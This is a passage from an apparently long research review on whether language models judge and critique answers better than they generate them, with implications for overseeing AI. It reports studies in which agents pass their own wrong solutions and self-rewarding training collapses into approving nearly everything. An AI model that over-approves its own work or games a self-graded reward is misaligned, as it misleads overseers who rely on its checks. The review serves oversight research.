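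Longer checking doesn't clearly lead to more corrections. Magistral Small produced 41% of its text after the first answer, while the distilled 7-billion-parameter model produced only 15%, yet both gained about 3 points. Models also tended to recheck more on easy problems. Qwen3-8B stated an answer about seven times per attempt on MATH500, the easiest test, and about four times on the much harder AIME problems.

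Kang and colleagues then trained two ordinary models on reasoning that they had cut off after the answer had appeared one to six times. Training on the longest version resulted in accuracy 4.05 points higher than training on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of these points and later corrections for 0.3. Training on longer reasoning therefore seems to have improved the models mainly as generators.

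None of this isolates the effect of reasoning length on error detection. That would require one model to check the same answers under different limits on reasoning length. OpenAI ran a similar experiment with its code reviewer, which found fewer bugs under a tighter limit.

### A model's own errors and other models' errors

Reasoning models also seem to be worse at detecting their own errors than other models' errors. In *RiddleBench* (2025), the reasoning model QwQ-32B recognised flawed reasoning 44.1% of the time when another model had written it, but only 17.3% of the time when QwQ-32B had written it. The two sets of errors differed, however, and QwQ-32B's own might have been harder to spot.

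*Verification Mirage* (2026) controls for this. Six models judged the same wrong answers to questions about medical images, without knowing which model had written each one. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's errors were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a model that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept 70% to 90% of its own. On questions like these, a model may simply misread the image the same way when it answers and when it judges.

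Agents that can run commands have an advantage in verification because they can test their work instead of rereading it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 89 computer tasks, such as repairing a formal proof until it compiles. Language models identified when each agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then recreated that moment and ran the official tests to see whether the solution was already right before the agent checked it.

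| Agent | First solution right | Wrong ones detected | Right ones passed | Detected errors repaired | Final solution right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 69.8% | 92.6% | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21.3% | 66.0% | 88.9% | 32.7% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8% | 53.8% | 93.1% | 75.7% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 57.8% | 89.8% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.2% | 49.6% | 91.5% | 75.5% | 78.7% |
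| Average of all ten | 31.9% | 61.4% | 90.3% | 49.4% | 57.3% |

The agents checked their work in nearly every case, but on average only 51.5% of the solutions that passed their checks were correct. Stronger agents tended to detect a smaller share of their errors but to repair far more of those they detected. The lower detection rate fits *Variation in Verification*, where stronger writers made errors that were harder to catch.

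The table probably understates what the strongest agents can do. GPT-5.5's correct first solutions and its repairs of detected errors account for an accuracy of about 68%, but its final accuracy was 78.7%. It must also have fixed some wrong solutions that its checks had not flagged, perhaps because it was still working on them. A person relying on those checks would have had no warning of these errors.

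### Combining many weak verifiers

A group of different verifiers may do better than one unreliable verifier. Weaver, the system in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combines up to 33 scoring models and language-model judges. Averaging their scores works poorly because some are much less accurate than others, and identifying the accurate ones normally takes a lot of labelled data.

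Weaver estimates their accuracy mostly from how often they agree. In a simplified version, two verifiers with accuracies a₁ and a₂ make independent errors, so they agree with probability

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Weaver turns each verifier's score into a yes-or-no vote, discards the weakest verifiers and gives more weight to the votes of accurate ones. It estimates accuracy from how often verifiers agree. Two verifiers that are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of answers, while two that are each right 60% of the time agree on only 52%. With three or more verifiers, the agreement rates of the different pairs are enough to work out the accuracy of each. Weaver needs labels for only about 1% of the questions, mainly to estimate how many answers are right.

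Weaver assumes that verifiers make unrelated errors. Verifiers that share a misconception also agree often, so Weaver could overestimate their accuracy. The benefit of adding verifiers did shrink, which the paper attributes to shared biases on hard questions.

The main experiment used 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B, on one mathematics test and three multiple-choice tests. On average, a single answer was right 68.4% of the time, the majority answer 72.2% and Weaver's choice 87.7%. At least one of the 100 answers was right for 91.9% of questions. The paper defines its gap as the shortfall from this last figure, which was 19.7 points with majority voting and 4.2 with Weaver. The GD gap, the gain from using Weaver's choice instead of a single answer, was 19.3 points.

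The distance to the best sampled answer has a weakness as a measure on multiple-choice tests. Some of the 100 attempts may reach the right letter by luck or bad reasoning, and a verifier that rejects them for that reason increases the distance.

A second comparison varied the size of both the generator and the verifiers.

| Generator | Largest verifiers | Majority vote | Weaver | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
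| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 8 billion | 57.2% | 70.0% | 12.8 points |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 72 billion | 71.6% | 87.6% | 16.0 points |

Weaver removed 30% of the majority vote's errors in the smaller setting and 56% in the larger one. This is encouraging, but the generator and verifiers grew together, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show that a model became better at checking itself. When the 70-billion-parameter model judged its own answers in the main experiment, the answers it chose scored within one point of a single unselected answer on all four tests.

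### When the checker gets more computation than the writer

A positive generator-discriminator (GD) gap can arise because checking is easier than writing, or just because the checking procedure uses more computation. In best-of-N, the discriminator chooses among N answers while the generator is scored on one, and a generative verifier adds a long check of each answer. The generator might have done equally well with the same computation.

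Tools create a similar imbalance. *RLSR* (2025) recommends widening the gap deliberately, for example by letting the judge run code while the generator must solve the problem by reasoning alone. This is useful for training, but the resulting gap is weak evidence of which task is harder for the model.

Majority voting is a simple way to use compute for generation. It samples many answers and picks the most common one, without a verifier. Montgomery and colleagues compared it with their small scoring model on 32 answers from a 32-billion-parameter generator.

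| Test | One answer | Highest score of 32 | Majority of 32 | Vote weighted by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 79.1% | 83.4% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 60.8% | 66.6% | 68.8% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 64.1% | 67.0% | 67.5% |
| GPQA (science) | 56.9% | 63.9% | 63.5% | 65.0% |

On AIME 2025, selection by score beats a single answer by 8.9 points, which the usual calculation would report as the GD gap. But the majority vote, which uses the same 32 answers and about 2% less computation in total, is 5.8 points better still. The sign of the gap therefore depends on whether the generator may use its extra answers. (Each AIME has only 30 problems, so 5.8 points is fewer than two problems. The narrow error margins in the study cover the choice of answers, not the choice of problems.)

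Selection by score fell further behind as the number of answers grew, and its accuracy eventually declined. A larger sample is more likely to include a convincing wrong answer. Suppose 2% of all answers are wrong but score higher than any right one. The chance of drawing at least one of them is 4% with two samples, 48% with 32 and 92% with 128. The possible drop between four and eight summaries in the 2022 critique experiments may have had the same cause.

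The weighted vote avoids most of this by adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If 20 solutions give "70" with an average score of 0.6 and a single one gives "12" with a score of 0.95, best-of-N picks "12", while the weighted vote picks "70" by 12 to 0.95. The weighted vote beat the plain majority on all four tests, by 0.5 to 2.2 points, with almost no extra computation. The verifier's scores therefore added information that the plain vote lacked, but the verifier was trained on labelled solutions by ten models, so the advantage isn't purely a gap between the generator's own ability to solve problems and its ability to judge solutions.

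Singhi and colleagues made a similar comparison for generative verifiers. If a check is λ times as long as a solution, then S solutions with V checks each cost

S(1 + λV)

in units of one solution. Their trained verifier had λ = 2, so eight solutions with four checks each cost 72 units, enough for a majority vote among 72 solutions.

With the same number of solutions, Llama 3.1 8B did better on competition mathematics with a verifier than with majority voting. With the same total computation, majority voting did better when the budget was small. The verifier needed 8 times as much computation to match majority voting, and 128 times as much to beat its best result by 3.8%, or about five of the 128 test problems. The verifier helped most on hard problems, and the overall pattern also held for a 70-billion-parameter model and a reasoning model.

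With equal computation, verification therefore beats majority voting only at large budgets. Majority voting stops improving at around 128 solutions because the most common answer no longer changes, while a verifier can still find a rare correct answer. Montgomery and colleagues also found that generative verification performed better once the budget was large enough. For a fixed budget, Singhi and colleagues recommend increasing the number of solutions faster than the number of checks.

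The comparison matters less for some kinds of oversight. Nobody can take a majority vote among 32 essays or proofs, since no two are the same, and a vote gives a person no reason to trust or reject a particular answer. An overseer may also be willing to use far more computation for checking than a developer used for writing. Unequal computation is a problem mainly when researchers use the gap as evidence that judging is easier than writing for a model.

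### Training on answers and training on verdicts

Reasoning models are usually trained by reinforcement learning on whether their final answers are right, which directly rewards the model as a generator. In *Trust, But Verify*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested how this training affects the model as a verifier. They trained Qwen2.5 models either on answers alone or on both answers and verdicts on those answers. Each model then solved problems from five mathematics tests and judged its own solutions.

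| Parameters | Training | Problems solved | Own solutions judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 1.1% | 20.2% |
| 1.5 billion | Answers | 24.0% | 26.8% |
| 1.5 billion | Answers and verdicts | 24.4% | 74.5% |
| 3 billion | None | 14.1% | 25.3% |
| 3 billion | Answers | 32.5% | 35.8% |
| 3 billion | Answers and verdicts | 33.5% | 74.3% |
| 7 billion | None | 17.5% | 50.5% |
| 7 billion | Answers | 41.7% | 46.6% |
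| 7 billion | Answers and verdicts | 42.9% | 69.2% |

Training on answers raised the share of problems the models solved by 18 to 24 points, while the accuracy of their verdicts on their own solutions rose by at most 10.5 points and fell for the largest model. A model that approved every solution it wrote would have a verdict accuracy equal to the share of problems it solved. The models trained on answers alone scored only 3 to 5 points above that baseline, so they apparently approved nearly everything they wrote.

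The large improvement from training on verdicts should be checked against the opposite strategy, rejecting every solution. The smallest model solves 24.4% of the problems, so rejecting everything could score up to 75.6%, slightly more than the 74.5% the model scored. The exact figure is lower if some answers lack the required format, which counts as a third verdict. On MATH500, where the model solves about half the problems, its verdicts were right 75.9% of the time, so it had learned to do more than reject solutions. In a more practical test, weighting votes by the models' own verdicts improved on a plain majority vote over four answers by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the largest.

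In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had every model judge solutions written by the same outside model, so the mix of answers did not change. They trained one copy of each Qwen2.5 model only on answers and another only on verdicts. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Parameters | Before training | Trained on answers | Trained on verdicts |
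|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to generate answers doesn't improve verification as much as it improves generation. The results for the two smaller models support this. When the largest model judged another model's work, training on answers helped almost as much as training on verdicts. Results from three small models can't show whether this trend continues, but they are a reason not to assume that much larger systems have the same imbalance.

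Learning to verify also improved the generators. The models trained only on verdicts solved about as many problems as those trained only on answers, and the largest did so with about a quarter as much text. Since G and D can rise together, better verification doesn't always widen the GD gap.

Both methods used an answer key to decide which verdicts to reward. Without one, a model that rewards its own answers can raise its score either by writing better answers or by grading them more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls the second outcome "always-yes collapse", in which the verifier approves almost every response. In one run without safeguards, the model's score on an instruction-following test fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps, to well below where it started.

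## Factual recall, open-ended writing and the kind of task

Most open-ended writing has no answer key, unlike much of mathematics. Davidson and colleagues divide generation-verification gaps into factual, computational and aesthetic ones, and the ground truth for measuring them gets weaker in that order.

| Kind of gap | Generating | Judging | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Recalling an answer | Recognising it | A record of the fact |
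| Computational | Finding a solution | Checking it | An answer key or a program, where one exists |
| Aesthetic | Producing good work | Preferring it to worse work | People's taste |

The source of an ability also becomes harder to trace as tasks move from factual recall to open-ended writing. Researchers can link knowledge of a fact to the sentences that state it, while skill at reasoning seems to draw on many scattered examples, and taste presumably on even more. Davidson and colleagues note that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone write it. Such a reader is better at judging writing than at critiquing it (a positive CD gap) or producing it (a positive GD gap).

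### Recognition comes before recall

Because a fact has identifiable sources, researchers can teach a model a new one and watch its abilities to generate and verify that fact develop. Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that a drug named Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and wrote ten differently worded sentences for each. They trained eight models on these sentences, a smaller one (3 to 4 billion parameters) and a larger one (11 to 14 billion) from each of the Gemma 3, Qwen3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 families. The training contained only statements, and the tests then asked what cures the disease (generation) and whether Hoibalbali does (verification).

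All eight models learned to recognise the facts before they could recall them. For a while, recognition could be well above chance when recall was still near zero. With more training, both abilities levelled off and the gap tended to close, sooner in larger models. However, the smaller Phi-4 model kept a gap throughout.

The models also had to reject false statements, such as "Hoibalbali cures malaria". Their accuracy on these hardly changed during training, which suggests that they hadn't simply learned to approve anything containing the new names. However, a claim that pairs an invented drug with a real disease is probably fairly easy to reject, and swapping two invented drugs would be a harder test.

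The researchers then trained the models on about 1,000 unrelated factual sentences. Recall collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy, especially in larger models.

Changing a fact created a more serious problem for oversight. When new training sentences named a different cure, the models switched to it in their own answers but still accepted the old one as well. The new sentences did not state that the old answer was now wrong, and real news often leaves this out too. Such a model would give a person the current answer but approve an outdated one in a document the person asked it to check.

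The GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models show traces of the same problem with the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly chart of popular songs. When asked whether a song held a certain position in a certain week, they were worse at rejecting a song that had held that position in an adjacent week than at rejecting another song from the top ten.

### Why smaller models can show wider gaps

Davidson and colleagues also tested both families on real records from 2002 to 2024 of closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, basketball scores and lottery draws. The models could neither recall nor recognise the answer for little-covered facts. A gap between recall and recognition appeared for better-covered facts, and the models could do both for the best-covered ones.

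The table averages across the three kinds of record. Its last column gives the gap expected if a model recognised every fact it could recall and guessed on the rest. Half of those guesses would be right, so this gap is half the share of facts the model can't recall.

| Model | Recalled | Judged correctly | Gap | Gap expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 73% | 28 points | 28 points |
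| GPT-5.4 mini | 30% | 63% | 33 | 35 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 39% | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 83% | 18 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 82% | 20 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 67% | 31 | 32 |

The gap is wider in smaller models, though guessing could explain nearly all of that difference. Smaller models are worse at both tasks, but lucky guesses make up for more of the lost accuracy in yes-or-no verdicts than in recall.

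These averages probably hide some real ability to recognize scores that the model can't recall. For games around 2013, GPT-5.4 recalled half of the scores, accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 84%, compared with the 75% it would get by guessing whenever it couldn't recall the score. Davidson and colleagues imagine Alice and Bob disagreeing about such a score when Alice is right. If GPT-5.4 judges each claim independently, it will accept Alice's and reject Bob's 70% of the time, do the reverse 2% of the time, accept both 10% of the time and reject both 18% of the time.

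The wider gap in smaller models on the factual tests can be consistent with the rising relative gap in mathematics. Larger models generally judge better in both, but in the factual tests they also recall much more, which narrows the absolute gap. Dividing each gap by the share of facts that the model couldn't recall gives a rough equivalent of the relative gap. From the largest model to the smallest, the results are 0.51, 0.47 and 0.39 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51, 0.53 and 0.48 for Gemini 3, so the smallest model in each family has the narrowest gap by this measure.

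The tasks also depend on different abilities. A model can check a calculation by reasoning, but it can't use reasoning to recover a score it never learned. When the researchers raised the models' reasoning effort from low to medium, recall barely changed. GPT-5.4 mini accepted more of the correct answers (91%, up from 71%) but rejected fewer of the wrong ones (43%, down from 54%).

No model declined to judge a proposed answer, although several declined to recall one. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for instance, reasoned that a set of old lottery numbers was probably a fabricated test. Such a verdict gives a person nothing to check. A useful critique of a wrong score would usually state the right one, which requires recall. A CD gap therefore seems likely on facts that a model can recognise but not recall, though Davidson and colleagues didn't ask for critiques.

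### Recognising an answer or sorting guesses

Song and colleagues found almost no gap on factual recall. They had 21 base models answer 3,610 trivia questions and then filter their own answers. Accuracy before filtering ranged from 6% to 46%, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the largest gain at any size was 0.79 percentage points, and many models lost accuracy. In the Qwen-2 family, the changes from the smallest to the largest model were −0.06, 0.04, 0.79 and 0.28 points.

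The models gave these verdicts in one word. On trivia, Song and colleagues didn't try having the models write out their reasoning before giving a score, the method that produced the rising relative gap in mathematics. But the difference in method can't fully explain the different results, because one-word verdicts raised Qwen-1.5 7B's accuracy by 7.4 points in mathematics and lowered it by 1.2 points on trivia.

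The apparent conflict arises mainly because the two studies got their answers from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the right answer half of the time and made up the wrong ones. Song and colleagues gave each model only its own answers. In that setup, a filter can't select a right answer that the model never produced, and the wrong answers are ones the model already rates as plausible.

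A made-up example shows how both results can hold for one model. Suppose a model always answers 40 out of 100 questions correctly and always gives the same wrong answer to each of the other 60. When it judges supplied answers, it is right on the 40 questions it knows and on 30 of the other 60, and it guesses on the remaining 30, getting half of them right. Its verdicts are therefore right 85% of the time, 45 points above its recall. Filtering its own answers would not raise its accuracy, because it gives the same answer each time it is asked a question.

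Davidson and colleagues suggest instead that the trivia questions cover such familiar facts that the models have fully learned them, which would close the gap. This fits poorly with models that got more than half of the questions wrong, unless nearly every fact was either fully learned or completely unknown. Giving the same model both tests on the same questions would help settle this, but neither study did.

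A model may therefore help check a claim from another source even if it couldn't have supplied the fact itself. Asking a model to recheck its own factual answers will probably help much less.

### Stories judged in pairs

Stories have no answer key at all. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, a model learns to write better ones from its own judgement:

1. The model writes eight stories for the same prompt.
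2. A frozen copy of the model from before training compares every pair on a single criterion, such as plot or character.
3. Each story's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins.
4. Every 100 training steps, the researchers add a new criterion. It gets half of the weight in the reward, and the earlier criteria share the other half.

The researchers keep changing the target because a fixed one encourages shortcuts. With absolute scores on a fixed rubric, the training score rose steadily, but the win rate against the original model didn't consistently improve. With training on a single criterion, the stories kept getting better on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

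With the full method, Qwen3 models' win rate over their original versions rose with size, reaching 75.2% at 14 billion parameters. But a Llama model with 3 billion parameters reached 76.4%, so size isn't the only influence. The judge and the writer start as the same model, so a larger model may improve more because it judges better or learns more from equally good judgements.

A test without training comes closer to measuring the GD gap. Qwen3 models wrote several stories and chose the best of their own, and GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories. The 8-billion-parameter model gained more from choosing than the 4-billion one for every number of stories tested. This suggests that the gap grows with scale, but the test covers only two sizes.

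How much the stories improved depends on who judges them. On one writing benchmark, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model to the original 69.3% of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 59.2%. The rubric scores Claude gave fell slightly, from 40.8 to 40.0. Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs and preferred the trained model 70.5% of the time. All three agreed on 70.8% of the pairs. If each had chosen the trained model independently 70.5% of the time, they would all agree on only about 38%, so their preferences reflect more than random individual taste.

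The kind of criterion also matters. Many criteria for health advice are easy to check, such as whether a response lists all the side effects of a treatment. For this task, absolute scores produced nearly as large an improvement as comparisons (13.4% against 14.6%). On stories, absolute scores did much worse than comparisons, with a win rate of 55.7% against 73.9%.

### Advice that a smaller writer doesn't follow

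The story experiments concern verdicts, while *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) tested written critiques on 1,000 writing tasks. A model wrote a draft and revised it twice, once with advice from a smaller critic and once with advice from a larger one. The table shows how the results changed with the larger critic, in points on a ten-point scale.

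| Writer | Critics compared | Rating of the critique | How well the writer followed it | Improvement from revising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 8B and 32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B and 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8B and 32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8B and 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B and 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

The larger critic's advice got better ratings every time, but the two smaller Qwen3 writers followed it less well. Their texts still improved slightly more with it than with the smaller critic's advice.

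In one example, a martial-arts story, the smaller critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and Qwen3-8B followed most of this advice. The larger critic suggested a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax, ending and dialogue. Its critique was rated higher (9.00 against 8.33), but Qwen3-8B adopted only isolated parts of it and scored 3.50 for following the advice, compared with 8.75 with the smaller critic.

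An overseer only has to understand and check a critique, so this result doesn't show that larger critics are less useful to people. The higher ratings are weak evidence that C rises with size on open-ended writing. But a person may find it harder to judge a proposal to redesign a whole story than a remark about one missing character.

Kim and colleagues also ran a control that was missing from Jin and colleagues' experiments with weak critics. They trained an 8-billion-parameter critic, rewarding it when its advice identified a real weakness, the writer followed the advice, and the text improved on that point. With this critic's advice, Qwen3-8B's revisions scored 2.78 points higher than its drafts on a 100-point scale. The gain was 0.97 points without any critique and 0.55 with a critique of a different text. Revising alone could therefore explain about a third of the improvement, and the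 rest depended on the content of the critique.

### Whether the judge shares the critic's blind spots

In the comparison of smaller and larger critics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B rated the critiques and the benchmark's automatic evaluator scored the texts. The critics were Qwen and Llama models, so gpt-oss-120B wasn't rating its own work. But if the critic and gpt-oss-120B both miss a plot hole, the critique can still get a high rating.

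Kim and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as a second judge on 800 revisions to test whether their training reward depended on the choice of judge. The two judges' top choices, including ties, overlapped for 89.5% of prompts. This suggests that the reward doesn't depend heavily on one judge's quirks, but both judges could still miss the same flaws. People judged only the final systems, on 50 prompts. Most of them preferred the writer trained with the new critic on 42 prompts and the original model on 3. This result supports the training method but is little evidence about the effect of critic size.

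*Rubric Curriculum RL* has a similar weakness. Its training judge is a copy of the writing model from before training, so it can't reward improvements it doesn't notice. The annotators' preferences make it unlikely that the 4-billion-parameter model only learned to satisfy this judge, but the annotators didn't compare stories by models of other sizes.

Choosing a judge from another company reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In Davidson and colleagues' factual tests, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same wrong basketball score 17.2% of the time, 2.3 times as often as they would if their errors were unrelated. Part of the overlap probably comes from older games that both models recall poorly. Researchers can find these shared errors by checking the league's records, but no such record exists for the quality of a story. They could plant a contradiction in the plot and see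 whether a critic finds it, but they would still need readers to say whether the story is dull.

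## How noisy the measurements are

Even with perfect judges, a gap measured on a few hundred questions can move by several points through luck alone. A trend in the CD gap is especially noisy because it compares four win rates, two for each model:

change in CD gap = (D − C for the large model) − (D − C for the small model)

### How many comparisons a trend needs

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured value and the value that unlimited data would give. For a win rate based on n independent comparisons, it is at most 0.5/√n. The squares of independent standard errors add up, so the standard error of the change is at most

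√(4 × 0.25/n) = 1/√n

Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of reporting a change that isn't there, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). To meet both criteria, the real change has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Detecting a change of 3 percentage points therefore takes n = (2.8/0.03)², or about 8,700 comparisons for each win rate and 35,000 in all.

Using the same questions and answers for D and C reduces this number considerably. When the discriminator and the critiques select the same answer, the difference between them is zero. When they select different answers, the method that selected the better one has an expected win rate of 75% against an answer picked at random from the two, and the other method has 25%, so the difference is plus or minus half a win. If they disagree on 30% of questions, about 1,300 questions per model are enough. Raters then have to compare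 answers only where the two methods disagree, though they must still check the critiques.

Different models also tend to do badly on the same questions, so comparing them on shared questions is more precise. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), this reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third. Detecting a 3-point difference between two scores then takes about 969 questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that pairing scores by question can reveal differences several times smaller, especially when random variation in a model's answers is the main source of noise.

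### What the studies used

The 2022 test set contained 770 summarization questions. With one comparison per question for each win rate, Saunders and colleagues could have reliably detected a change in the CD gap of at least about 10 points without pairing, or about 4 points with the pairing described above. With N = 2, the GD and GC gaps can't exceed 25 points, so they could have found "no trend" even if there was a substantial one.

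The error bars show one standard error on each side, while a 95% interval is almost twice as wide. If two bars of equal length just touch, the results differ by 1.4 standard errors of the difference. Chance alone produces a difference at least that large about 16% of the time.

Testing only a few models also makes a trend hard to establish. If the gap has no relation to scale, five models still fall into perfect rising or falling order 1.7% of the time, or 8.3% if one neighbouring pair may be out of order. Four models fall into perfect order 8.3% of the time, so their order alone can't establish a trend at the 5% level. The seven Qwen-1.5 models that Song and colleagues tested are stronger evidence, because only one neighbouring pair of relative gaps was out of order, which would happen by chance about 0.3% of the time. The rise is probably real, although better answers may explain much of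 it.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each of 1,320 GSM8K questions, but these 169,000 answers aren't all independent observations. Sampling more answers per question reduces the noise from the model's random word choice, but not the noise from the choice of test questions. In another of Miller's examples, sampling six answers per question instead of one reduces the variance by 56%, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than 67%.

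Related questions cause a similar problem. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The test was therefore as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Saunders and colleagues allowed for this in some of their error bars by resampling whole passages.

### A rate based on four cases

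A large test can still contain very few of the cases needed for a particular measurement. *Hard2Verify* has 1,860 labelled steps, but Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Any estimate of how often it accepts its own fully correct work is therefore based on only those four. If it accepted all four, the 95% confidence interval would run from 40% to 100%. If it accepted three, the interval would run from 19% to 99%. That one changed verdict would lower the model's balanced accuracy by 12.5 points.

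*Hard2Verify* calculates self-verification rates over steps instead of whole solutions, which gives many more cases. But the correctness of steps in the same solution is often correlated, so the effective sample is much smaller than the number of steps.

Estimating a true positive rate of about 90% to within 10 points takes roughly 35 correct solutions. At Claude Sonnet 4's success rate, experts would have to label about 630 solutions to find that many, which would take almost 950 hours at 90 minutes each. Scaling studies are particularly prone to this problem because weak writers produce few correct answers for measuring the true positive rate, and strong writers produce few flawed ones for measuring the true negative rate.

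### Raters and judges that make mistakes

In 2022, raters agreed about 75% of the time on which of two answers was better. If each comparison has a right answer and raters err independently, each rater is right about 85% of the time. Random errors at this rate would move every win rate about 30% of the way toward 50%. A real 3-point change would then appear as 2.1 points, and detecting it would take twice as many comparisons as with error-free raters.

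Systematic labeling errors can bias D in either direction. If labelers and the model miss the same kind of flaw, the model is marked correct for accepting flawed answers, and D looks too high. If the model detects flaws that labelers miss, as GPT-4 did in Laban and colleagues' test, D looks too low. As models become better than labelers at finding flaws, the errors could shift from overstating D to understating it, and oversight might seem to stall while it is improving.

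When a language model supplies the ground truth, researchers can correct for its known error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the formula

corrected accuracy = (share accepted + true negative rate − 1) / (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of flawed ones, so it accepts 30% of flawed ones. If it accepts 66% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy is (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30), or 60%. For a judge that barely beats guessing, the denominator is close to zero, so a small mistake in the estimated error rates produces a large mistake in the corrected accuracy.

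The correction can also make a comparison between models less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate according to the answer key, but 12.7 points less accurate according to the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large. Correcting both models' results with the same error rates increased this false deficit to 33.0 points, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen, so one set of error rates couldn't fit both models.

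This is a serious problem for studies of scale, because *Variation in Verification* found that verifiers reject a far smaller share of a stronger writer's errors. A fixed judge therefore tends to overstate how much G improves. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a correction that lets error rates vary between kinds of output.

Fiedler got the best results from PPI++, which needs human labels for a sample of each model's answers. It starts from the average human label, then adjusts it by how much the judge's average on the full test differs from its average on the labelled sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse, so the estimate then relies more on the human labels. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead in biology, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8.

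The choice of judge and the wording of its prompt also add error, which most error bars leave out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that including this error made standard errors two to three times as large in tests of safety and political ideology. Adding questions makes the usual confidence intervals more misleading, because the intervals narrow around a value that depends on one judge and one prompt.

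Subtracting one score from another to get a gap cancels some of this error. On MT-Bench, a test of chat answers, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes over 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to differences in how generous the judges are. A judge that adds a point to every answer leaves D − C unchanged, but one that is more generous to large models' answers, or to confident ones, changes it.

### Which way the design pushes the result

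The checking program helps C but not D, so the measured CD gap is too low. On RACE, if half of the model's answers are right, the program raises accuracy after selection by at least 4 points even when the critic guesses blindly. Saunders and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models grow. If it does, the measured CD gap would rise with scale even if models still explained the same share of what they detected.

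Ceilings and floors have the opposite effect on a positive CD gap. If all questions are equally hard, the earlier formula for the GD gap on code gives a CD gap of

2p(1 − p)(a_D − a_C)

where p is the generator's accuracy, and a_D and a_C show how often the discriminator and the critiques select the right answer when only one of the two is right. Suppose a_D and a_C stay at 80% and 70%. The CD gap is 5 points when the generator is right half the time and 1.8 points when it is right 90% of the time. The gap appears to be closing, but the critiques are no closer to the verdicts than before. Near the floor, where the generator is almost always wrong, the gap disappears in the same way. Sampling both answers with little randomness also makes the gap smaller, because it leaves less to choose between.

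The wording of a prompt can reverse the apparent effect of scale. *Hard2Verify* asked verifiers for the first wrong step in two ways, directly and by having them label every step. The table gives the harmonic mean of their success rates on correct and flawed solutions.

| Model | Asked for the first wrong step | Asked to label every step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 34.3 | 29.1 |
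| Qwen3, 14 billion | 37.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.8 | 31.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5 | 69.7 | 75.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter model beats the 32-billion one by 7.4 points with the direct question but loses by 2.0 points with the prompt that asks for a label on every step. Labelling every step helped the strongest models and hurt several weaker ones, so a study that used only this prompt would find a steeper improvement with capability. The answer format also affected Song and colleagues' results, where multiple-choice verdicts turned some gains from filtering into losses.

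Differences between model families can create or hide a trend with scale, and we can't predict which. If the small models come mostly from a family that is good at judging and the large ones from a family that isn't, the combined data may show no benefit from scale even if judging improves with scale within every family. The five models from 2022 had different pretraining data, so even a clear trend among them might not have been due to scale.

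Some other faults have a more predictable effect:

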